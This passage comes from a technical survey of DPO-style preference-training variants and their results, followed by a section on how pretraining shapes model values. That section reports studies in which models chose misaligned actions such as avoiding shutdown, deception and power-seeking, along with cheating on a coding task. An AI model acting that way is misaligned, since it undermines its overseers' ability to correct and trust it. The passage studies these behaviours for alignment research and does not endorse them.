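| 0.1 to 0.3 | MaPPO | −0.008 | −0.249 | 15.6% |

The methods differ much less on pairs with larger gaps, where Δ is closer to 1. For gaps between 0.3 and 0.5, DPO's average change is still −0.126, although only 11.3% of the chosen responses became less likely. The log-likelihood of those responses must have fallen by more than 1 per token on average, so large drops in a small minority of responses account for the negative average.

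In one example pair, both responses correctly work out how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Their scores are 0.95 and 0.91, so Δ is 0.04. DPO lowered the chosen response's log-likelihood from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected response's from −43.4 to −443.2. With MaPPO they ended at −10.4 and −321.1. The rejected response's log-likelihood still fell by 278, far more than a push at 4% strength would suggest, so most of the fall probably came from training on other pairs.

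The next table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged both.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.2 | 26.7 | 29.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
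| Llama 3 8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |

MaPPO also protected mathematical ability. DPO lowered the 7B Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 81.7 to 71.3, while MaPPO left it at 80.1.

Using the reward gap does not by itself explain MaPPO's improvement over DPO. RPO also uses the gap, training the implicit reward gap to match the reward model's. With the same 7B model, it scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.2 on Arena-Hard, barely more than DPO. Replacing the reward model with a poor one reduced MaPPO's scores but left them above those of DPO with the same reward model. Both results suggest that weakening the rejected term helps even when the weights are imprecise. A useful control would be to replace the weights with a constant equal to the average Δ.

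### PIPA: the reference model as a constraint

In *PIPA*, Li, Wang and Liu (2025) use the model's own likelihoods as the prior. They start from responses labeled correct or incorrect and want to estimate the probability of a response given that it is correct. SFT on the correct responses estimates this directly but discards the incorrect ones. With an assumption about how the two groups relate to the prior, the incorrect responses can also inform the estimate.

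In PIPA-M, correct and incorrect responses together must follow the reference model's distribution. Let π(y) be the trained model's probability of a response and g the estimated chance that a response to this prompt is correct. Bayes' rule then gives

P(correct | y) = π(y) × g / π_ref(y)

In PIPA-N, only the incorrect responses follow the reference distribution, and Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds that y is correct = π(y) × g / [π_ref(y) × (1 − g)]

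Both methods then maximize the probability of the recorded labels. If g is 0.3 in the four-answer example and training has raised B's probability from 0.20 to 0.50, PIPA-M estimates a 75% chance that B is correct, and PIPA-N estimates 52%.

PIPA-M limits how much training can raise a response's probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so π(y) can be at most π_ref(y)/g, which is 0.67 for B. If 30% of what the reference model writes is correct, keeping only the correct responses cannot make any of them more than 3.3 times as common. The limit is loose in practice because Li and colleagues apply the formula to each token, so small increases multiply over a long response, and because they clip the estimated probability only for incorrect responses.

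With g held fixed, PIPA-M's gradient pushes a correct token up with constant strength, exactly as in SFT. It pushes an incorrect token down with strength P/(1 − P), where P is the token's estimated chance of being correct. If P is 0.3 when the token's probability equals its reference value, the push is 0.43. When the probability has fallen to a tenth of that value, P is 0.03 and the push is about 0.03. Training therefore nearly stops pushing an incorrect token down once it is much less likely than it was under the reference model.

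Li and colleagues also use this framework to show that DPO implicitly assumes that rejected responses follow the reference distribution and that correct and incorrect responses are equally common. KTO shares the first assumption but replaces the second with an estimate based on the KL divergence. PIPA instead learns g, using an extra output layer on the model being trained.

They tested the methods on mathematics with two 7-billion-parameter models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen. The table gives accuracy after training on paired solutions with one label each.

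| Method | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.4 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 69.1 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| KTO | 76.7 | 62.5 | 47.4 | 46.5 |
| PIPA-M | 79.1 | 73.8 | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| PIPA-N | 80.3 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 47.3 |

PIPA-M beat every baseline in these four columns, while PIPA-N fell below DPO in one.

It is less clear that an accurate prior caused the gains. Both versions used a model trained only on correct solutions as the prior, which matches neither version's assumption. When the researchers fitted the priors that the theory calls for, by further training on all solutions for PIPA-M or on incorrect ones for PIPA-N, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points in all four comparisons. They suggest that a few passes through the data were too little to fit those distributions. Fixing g at 0.5 instead of learning it lowered accuracy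 more, from 78.2% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 51.8% to 47.9% on MATH. Learning how often responses are correct apparently mattered more than refining the prior over responses.

### Gate-DPO: current likelihood as a brake

Squeezing does most harm when training pushes down a response that is already very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* therefore sets the factor c from the rejected response's current likelihood:

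c = σ(α × (s − τ))

Here s measures how likely the rejected response is under the model, τ is the threshold at which the factor equals one half, and α sets how sharply the factor changes. One version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities for s, with τ at 0.10 and α at 50.

| Geometric mean probability of the rejected tokens | Factor c |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 |
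| 0.01 | 0.01 |

The method, Gate-DPO, recomputes the factor at each step but treats it as a constant when calculating the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss by changing the factor.

In the four-answer example, the gate leaves the push on A or B almost unchanged and removes 99% of the push on D. For long responses, the gate depends on the likelihood of a typical token rather than that of the whole text. The weakest model's incorrect programs in Cai and colleagues' experiments had a geometric mean token likelihood of 0.68, so the gate would leave the push on them at full strength even though the trained model would practically never write them. This is reasonable because the model applies softmax to one token at a time, so squeezing also happens token by token.

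Another version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response. Its threshold is 0.005, and with α at 50 its factor never falls below 0.44.

The gate also affects the update weight. If the rejected response has lost probability, multiplying h⁻ by c makes the margin smaller, so the weight shrinks more slowly and training keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability for longer.

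The main experiment trained Pythia-410M on 5,001 pairs from HH-RLHF for five epochs, with β = 0.1. All figures are changes in log-likelihood relative to the SFT model. "Unrelated text" includes answers to other prompts and shuffled words.

| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen response | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
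| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gate-DPO reversed the fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but reduced the gain in the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by about 40%. In the paper's tests of different thresholds, reportedly run with the same training budget, the chosen response's change was −4.8 under DPO and +3.5 under the first version of the gate. The direction of the effect is the same in both sets of results, but its exact size is uncertain.

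It is also uncertain whether the benefit comes from detecting unlikely responses. The 10th-percentile version's factor averaged 0.58 to 0.69 over training, so a constant factor near 0.6 would be the natural control. DPO-Shift applies the same factor to all pairs at a given point in training, but its result is so close to DPO's that its factor was probably near 1 in this experiment, too high to serve as that control.

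The problem varied greatly among models. Under DPO on HH-RLHF, the chosen response changed by −6.2 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model but by only −0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, the chosen response gained 1.1 in LLaMA-7B without any gate.

### Anchors: targets for absolute likelihood

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalizes the model only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

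loss = −log σ(β × (h⁺ − h⁻ − λ × max(0, −h⁺)))

While h⁺ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Once h⁺ is negative, the expression in parentheses becomes (1 + λ) × h⁺ − h⁻, so the loss pushes h⁺ up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes h⁻ down. If h⁺ and h⁻ are both −10, with β at 0.1 and λ at 5, the loss is about 5.0, compared with 0.69 under ordinary DPO. The added term penalizes the model when the chosen response's likelihood falls below its reference value, but it doesn't directly limit how far the rejected response's likelihood can fall.

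Cal-DPO gives both responses a target. In the form that *Gradient-Gated DPO* uses, its loss is

DPO loss + (h⁺ − 1/(2β))² + (h⁻ + 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.1, the squared terms pull the chosen response's log-likelihood towards 5 above its reference value and the rejected response's towards 5 below. An increase of 5 would make the chosen response about 148 times as likely. If both responses reached their targets, the reward margin would be 1.

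The targets don't depend on the prior. A chosen response with a prior probability of 0.20, like B in the four-answer example, can become at most five times as likely, so it can't reach its target. A long response with a tiny likelihood has ample room to reach it. The squared terms also dominate at the start of training, when the derivative of each with respect to its h has magnitude 10, compared with 0.05 for the DPO term. Cal-DPO is therefore mostly a regression towards fixed targets. In the Pythia experiment, the rejected response's log-likelihood fell by 6.7, more than the target of 5, while the chosen response's rose by only 1.0.

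### Offsets: how large a margin a pair needs

DPO with an offset subtracts a number from the reward margin before applying σ, so the margin must exceed that number before the loss falls below 0.69. The offset is usually larger when a labeller or reward model rated the chosen response much higher. Each pair's starting weight is βσ(offset), so pairs no longer all start with the same weight. With β at 0.1, the starting weight is 0.050 for an offset of 0, 0.073 for 1 and 0.095 for 3.

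In the same formula, removing the reference model is equivalent to setting the offset to −β × reference margin, which exactly cancels the reference model's contribution. A reference-free loss is therefore DPO with a higher required margin for pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly (where the offset is positive) and a lower one for the others (where it is negative). The published offset methods instead base their offsets on the strength of the preference, which may be unrelated to the model's prior likelihoods.

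A strong preference can also be an uncertain one, for instance if the prompt is ambiguous. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, add a scale q for each prompt:

loss = −log σ((reward margin − offset) / q)

A larger q leaves the required margin unchanged but reduces the penalty for missing it by a given amount. Most prompts have only one pair, which is not enough to determine q, so the researchers train a small network to predict it from the prompt. To get the network's training data, they train five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each one to compute margins for the prompts it was not trained on. They acknowledge that q may capture errors by these models as well as uncertainty among labellers.

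The best version of the method also divides each log-likelihood ratio by the response's length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with this version scored 21.6 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4 for DPO and 15.3 for SimPO. On 400 prompts from HelpSteer3, a reward model rated its responses higher than DPO's 68% of the time. This version combines an offset, a learned scale and length normalization, so its lead over DPO doesn't show how much each one contributed.

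### Changing the divergence

Developers can also change the penalty from which the loss derives. Let u be the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). The KL divergence is the average of u × log u over the reference model's responses. An f-divergence replaces u × log u with another function f(u). Repeating the DPO derivation gives a reward of βf′(u) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the loss becomes

−log σ(βf′(u⁺) − βf′(u⁻))

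The derivation uses only the fact that the slope of the objective is zero at the optimum. Losses can therefore be built from nonconvex functions f as well as convex ones, provided that the optimal model gives every response a nonzero probability.

The function f determines how much weight each response's gradient gets. The multiplier is u × f″(u), where u is the response's probability divided by its reference probability. In DPO, it is 1 for both responses. Adding u²/2 to the KL function, for example, makes it 1 + u. If the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability and the chosen one is unchanged, the multiplier is 1.1 for the rejected response and 2 for the chosen one. But if both have fallen to a hundredth, both multipliers are 1.01, so this choice offers little protection once displacement is large.

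It has more effect on responses that gain probability. With β at 0.1, making a response 100 times as likely raises its implicit reward by about 10, compared with 0.46 in DPO. The loss therefore flattens much sooner, which limits how far training raises the probability of a response that was unlikely under the reference model.

### Adjusting β during training

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, leave the form of the DPO loss alone and change β after each step. They aim to stop the factor σ(−reward margin) from shrinking as margins grow. If m is the average growth in the log-likelihood gap over a batch and z the target reward margin, the rule is

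new β = β × exp(−η × (βm − z))

where η controls the speed of adjustment. If the average reward margin is above the target, β falls, and if it is below, β rises. For a steady positive m, β settles at z/m, provided that η × z is less than 2 and β starts close enough to that value. With a target of 0.5, an average growth of 20 leads to a β of 0.025, and a growth of 50 leads to 0.01.

In LSC-DPO, β falls as the model moves away from the reference, so the reference constrains the model less. This works against premature satisfaction, in which updates fade before a wrong ranking is reversed, but it also weakens protection against drift. DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO instead constrain the model more as it moves away from their targets.

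On AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO scored 22.7 for Llama 3 8B and 22.1 for Qwen3 8B, compared with 19.2 and 17.2 for DPO. Schedules that changed β in a predetermined way scored between 19.1 and 20.3 on the Llama model, so responding to the margins seems to help. But the measured change in the loss was small. Qu and colleagues report that σ(m′)σ(−m′), where m′ is the reward margin, averaged 0.237 for DPO and 0.244 for LSC-DPO after the adjustments began. If the margin had been constant, σ(−m′) would have been about 0.39 for DPO and 0.42 for LSC-DPO, compared with 0.50 at the start. DPO was still far from the point where updates vanish, so the extra signal only partly explains a gain of several points.

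### A reference model that moves

Another way to keep updates from fading is to change the reference model during training. The 2024 paper "Learn Your Reference Model" either replaces the reference with a copy of the current model at regular intervals or moves it slightly towards the current model by averaging the two models' parameters.

Replacing the reference with the current model resets every reward margin to zero and every update weight to β/2. With a fixed reference and β at 0.1, the weight for the earlier pair with a reference margin of −50 falls to 1.3% of its starting value by the time the ranking reverses. Replacing the reference each time the model's log-likelihood margin rises by 10 keeps the weight at or above 54% of its starting value.

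Replacing the reference during training means that no fixed point restrains the model. After several replacements, the model can be far from where it began even though the loss measures only a small departure from the latest reference. Training also counts the same labels repeatedly, which has the effect of a smaller β, as described earlier. If the reference followed the model at every step, the weight would always be β/2. The Unlikelihood method also had a constant weight, and it produced meaningless text.

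In Pre-DPO, from 2025, developers first run preference training in the usual way. They then go back to the original SFT model and train it with the model from the first run as the reference. Reward margins therefore differ between pairs from the first step. With β at 0.1, the earlier calculation for mismatched models gives a starting weight of 0.088 for a pair whose gap the first run widened by 20, and 0.012 for one whose gap it narrowed by 20.

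Pre-DPO thus gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned and less to pairs that conflicted with the rest of the data. Selective DPO makes a similar distinction but deletes the difficult pairs, so Pre-DPO probably has the benefits and risks of filtering to a lesser degree. Pre-DPO's reference model comes from the same SFT model as the model being trained, which may avoid the mismatch that Liu, Liu and Cohan suspected when they used reference models from other families.

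### Weighing the comparisons

The DPO baseline's score varies so much among papers that outscoring it can mean little. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.5 in Lan and colleagues' experiments and 28.4 in Song and colleagues' experiments. DPO with a Llama 3 8B model scored 48.2 in the FocalPO experiments. Different training data and judges explain some of the variation, but the range is about twice the largest gain in the MaPPO table.

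Settings can also favor a new method. Lan and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for every model, although Liu, Liu and Cohan had found better results for DPO at 0.01 to 0.02. Their listed settings appear to give SimPO a β of 0.1 as well, with a target margin of 1. To meet that margin, the chosen response's average log-probability per token would have to exceed the rejected response's by 10, compared with 0.5 at the settings Meng and colleagues recommend. In the PIPA experiments, each method used the best of three learning rates, but DPO's best was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have raised its scores.

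Which method scores better, and by how much, can depend on the evaluation. Adding Ren and Sutherland's remedy, SFT on both responses, to an iterative form of DPO raised the 7B Qwen model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.8 to 51.4 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 46.9 to 33.5. For the same model, MaPPO led DPO by 14 points on Arena-Hard, but when GPT-4.1 compared their responses directly, MaPPO won only 52.9% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Human raters favored MaPPO more strongly. On 1,000 prompts with five raters each, the majority preferred it 59.4% of the time.

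None of these experiments trained a model with more than 14 billion parameters, and the most detailed likelihood measurements for Gate-DPO come from a model with only 410 million. At that size, models trained with either DPO or Gate-DPO often produced repetitive text. In one sample, the DPO model described the sea as "flat" more than 50 times in a row.

Raising the likelihood of chosen responses does not reliably improve a model's output. Li and colleagues found that correct solutions lost probability under DPO when labels applied to whole solutions, but gained it when each step had its own label. They suggest that many steps in wrong solutions are correct, so lowering the probability of a whole solution also lowers the probability of good reasoning. But accuracy hardly changed. For the DeepSeek model, it rose from 68.4% to 68.5% on GSM8K and from 46.9% to 47.0% on MATH. IPO similarly prevented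 most of the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses in the Pythia experiment, yet it scored only 8.6 on AlpacaEval 2 in a comparison by Qu and colleagues, where DPO scored 19.2.

The direct evidence for Gate-DPO is weak too. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated models with their ungated counterparts on 30 prompts, picking the response closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models won more than half the time in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 69%. But with only 30 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 9 points, and the comparisons share the same prompts, so the 32 results are not independent. Half of the comparisons used LLaMA-7B, in which DPO had barely lowered the chosen response's likelihood. If the gate improved that model's answers, it probably didn't do so by preventing displacement.

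## Values and beliefs the model holds before preference training

A reference margin compares the likelihoods of two particular texts. A model's beliefs and values show in its answers across many wordings, so no single likelihood can reveal them. A model can give the chosen response a very low likelihood even if it asserts the same thing in different words whenever someone asks.

### Likelihood and belief

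Suppose that a model gives four sentences these log-likelihoods (the numbers are invented).

| Style | "Canberra is Australia's capital" | "Sydney is Australia's capital" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | −12 | −16 |
| Mock-Elizabethan English | −35 | −39 |

In either style, the true sentence is about 55 times as likely as the false one. But if a labeller prefers the true Elizabethan sentence to the false plain one, the reference margin is −19. A filter based on that margin would wrongly flag the label as contrary to the model's beliefs, when the margin is negative only because the style is unusual. Training on the pair would promote the style along with the fact.

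*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same problem for grammar. The small model GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a lower likelihood than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually write about one moon. When two sentences differed in little except grammar, the models tested gave the grammatical one a higher likelihood about 80% of the time. Likelihood was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the researchers pooled sentences that weren't matched in this way.

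A matched comparison can therefore isolate a fact, as each row of the table does. But it still measures which text is more likely to occur, so a popular misconception can have a higher likelihood than the truth because more people have written it down.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a measure of belief that does not depend on the likelihood of the sentence itself. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree and all the ways to disagree:

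strength of belief in p = P(agree) / [P(agree) + P(disagree)]

If the model agrees with probability 0.30, disagrees with probability 0.10 and otherwise avoids the question, the result is 0.75. The measure can still vary with the wording of the question, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for models that can lie.

They also doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs at all, because a false belief is defective, whereas a prediction can be good even when the predicted sentence is false. Training that rewards truthfulness could make truth the standard for a model's internal states, so on this view some models may acquire their first beliefs during preference training.

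*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a behavioral definition, under which a model believes a claim if it consistently gives that claim, or something similar, when asked directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets stricter criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief. The representation should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. The studies of values below rely on behavior or on the likelihoods of short answers.

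### Values from the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that pretraining shapes later behavior. It compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their training text about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two had ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other.

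To measure misalignment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate scenarios from texts about AI safety. Each scenario offered two actions, one misaligned but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. They presented each scenario in eight formats, including both orders of the actions. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those from textbooks. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

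| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34% of article scenarios, and the one trained with extra aligned documents did so in 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points before post-training to 25 after it, so about 70% of it remained. That figure is approximate because the prompts used before and after post-training differed.

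The model trained on extra misaligned documents was an exception to the pattern. After post-training, it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, so a worse starting point does not always lead to a worse final model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior can make that behavior easier for later training to target.

Post-training also did little to target the gap directly, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. The results combine SFT and DPO, so they do not show how much DPO contributed. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. A choice between two written options also may not predict what a model would do in a longer task.

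*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared values in existing model families using one-word answers, which largely avoid differences in length and style. Asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama models favored words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma models favored words about love and relationships. The difference was already present in the token probabilities of the pretrained models.

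The researchers then trained a reward model from each family on the same pairs with the same settings. On the prompt they tracked, the difference shrank early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In separate runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. They also trained reward models based on Qwen, and those still differed from both of the other families after that many pairs.

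The loss for these reward models has no reference model or KL penalty, so the values that persisted must have come from the initial parameters. Removing the reference model from a preference loss would therefore not erase inherited values.

### Values during fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' values from supervised fine-tuning through preference training. They asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, sampled five responses to each, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was supportive, opposed or neutral. They measured a model's values by the average share of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

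SFT changed these shares quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, instead raised the supportive share by 15 points. Both shifts match the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive. However, 62% of a sample of the neutral WildChat examples resembled refusals, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the question.

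Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, and reported little or no further change with UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They found that the two responses in most pairs take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in tone, length or style. If both responses support immigration, the label doesn't indicate whether the model should support it.

To test this explanation, they had a larger model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. The table shows how many percentage points the share of supporting responses changed when they marked the supporting response as chosen. It also gives their results for ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, which appear to come from the same Llama model.

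| Topic | Pairs | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Abortion | Support over opposition | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Immigration | Support over opposition | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Climate action | UltraFeedback | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| Climate action | Support over opposition | +5 | +44 | +24 |

The DPO results strongly support the explanation. Contrasting pairs changed the model's stance far more than UltraFeedback did, although there were fewer than a sixth as many of them. The PPO and SimPO results fit it less well, because with both methods UltraFeedback raised support for immigration and climate action more than the pairs designed to raise it. Increases of 20 and 27 points are also hard to call minimal.

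Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored similarly to the production models on tests of misalignment, unsafe responses and cheating on a programming task. The researchers caution that other model families may differ. The comparison covers only the later training that Gemini actually received, so it doesn't show what preference training could do with pairs that target these properties.

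In *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents describing the traits it should have, then used SFT on conversations displaying those traits. They report that the conversations instilled the traits in a way that held up even in situations unlike the training examples.

### Returning towards the pretrained model

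Values that a model acquires in fine-tuning may be easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two tendencies, together called elasticity. A pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of responses ("resistance"). If training moves the model away from that distribution and later training pushes it back, the model returns faster the farther it had moved ("rebound").

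"Language Models Resist Alignment" treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Under assumptions about how the data is distributed, a small amount of new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

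To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during SFT. They trained earlier versions on responses from later ones, and later versions on responses from earlier ones. Training loss was lower for the later versions trained on earlier responses in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were clear, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the earlier versions' responses may have been easier to predict. The experiment also tested a return to an earlier stage of SFT, not to the pretrained model.

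The rebound experiment is more persuasive. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe responses or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more safe or positive examples began the second stage with better scores but ended it with worse ones. A higher starting score would explain a faster decline, but not a lower final score. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. All these experiments used SFT, so they do not show how quickly preference pairs would produce or reverse the same changes.

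Later results complicate the explanation based on dataset size. Tice and colleagues cite elasticity as a reason to intervene in pretraining, but they also found that the timing of the data mattered, which the compression theory does not account for. A model trained with about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents spread throughout training chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time after post-training. Adding only 0.5 billion tokens at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well, with a rate of 15.2%.

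### When one round becomes the next round's prior

Developers often run preference training in rounds, each with a different aim. If the model from the first round is the reference for the second, the posterior formula gives a simple prediction. With the same β in both rounds, the final model is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp([r₁(y) + r₂(y)] / β)

where π_ref is the original reference and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards from the two rounds. The second reward adds to the first without replacing it. The model should lose a preference from the first round only to the extent that the second reward favors the opposite response.

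In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four datasets, in both orders. They measured all reward margins, and the reward accuracy based on them, against the original model. The table shows what happened to the first round's preferences.

| Dataset | First aim, then second | Margin after each round | Reward accuracy after each round |
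|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 0.93, 0.71 | 67.0%, 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 0.73, 0.23 | 66.1%, 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, coherent | 4.05, 3.78 | 86.1%, 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, verbose | 0.93, 0.72 | 66.0%, 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 14.07, 16.93 | 95.6%, 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 0.62, 1.23 | 67.3%, 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 8.20, 15.11 | 85.1%, 87.8% |
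| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instructions | 5.33, 13.11 | 82.4%, 84.1% |

The second round weakened the earlier preference in some cases and strengthened it in others, broadly as the formula predicts. In UltraFeedback, the responses that best follow instructions are often the most honest too, so training for one aim raised the margin for the other. In HH-RLHF, training for harmlessness alone lowered the margin for helpfulness to −0.51 before the second round began. The effect of the second round also depended on how strong the first preference was, as the fifth and sixth rows show. The very large harmlessness margin grew further. Reward accuracy for helpfulness fell by almost ten points, even though the average helpfulness margin rose.

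Bhandari and colleagues also found that in every run, the second round's gradients were almost at right angles to the direction that would have served the first aim. They take this as evidence that the aims do not directly conflict. The evidence is weak, because gradients from small batches are noisy and almost any two directions in a space of 84 million trainable parameters are nearly at right angles. A slight opposition could still add up if it were repeated at every step.

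### Why preference training often leaves values in place

DPO had little effect in *Value Drifts*, and the best explanation is that the responses in each preference pair differed too little. Pairs with more contrast produced large changes, which would not have happened if the prior were too strong to move or the updates too few. Typicality bias may make the problem worse, because when raters favor familiar text, their choices partly match the model's existing likelihoods.

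Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes under PPO and SimPO to PPO's KL penalty and SimPO's target margin, but too little training is at least as plausible, because they trained both at a twentieth of DPO's learning rate. A weaker KL penalty did allow larger changes, so the penalty explains part of the result. Changing SimPO's margin made little difference, as one would expect if the learning rate was the main limit. UltraFeedback also gave both methods about six times as many pairs, which could explain why it sometimes produced larger changes than the contrasting pairs did.

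PPO does not always preserve a model's values either. In models that began with SFT on Alpaca, it raised opposition by up to 54 points when the chosen response expressed opposition. The paper reports identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be wrong, and the 54-point figure needs checking.

Reversing the labels on the contrasting pairs gives a cleaner test of the prior, because the texts and the number of updates stay the same. DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the chosen responses supported it, and its opposition by 46 points when they opposed it. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the increases were 56 and 16 points. The starting point mattered much more for Qwen than for Llama.

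Under the posterior formula, the same increase in log-odds raises a stance's probability much less if the stance was rare before training. An increase of 2 takes a stance from 50% to 88%, but from 2% to only 13%. Bhatia and colleagues give a different explanation, that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high likelihood. That cannot be the reason, since every pair starts with the same update weight.

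Reversed rankings are rare, but this does not settle the question, because a model can change its stance through wordings that appear in none of the pairs. A better test would give the four models from *Alignment Pretraining* preference pairs that contrast directly on deception and power-seeking, and train each model for several lengths of time. If the gap between the models closed quickly, the earlier pairs lacked the relevant contrast. If it closed only after long training, the models needed more updates. If it never closed, the prior would be the likely obstacle.
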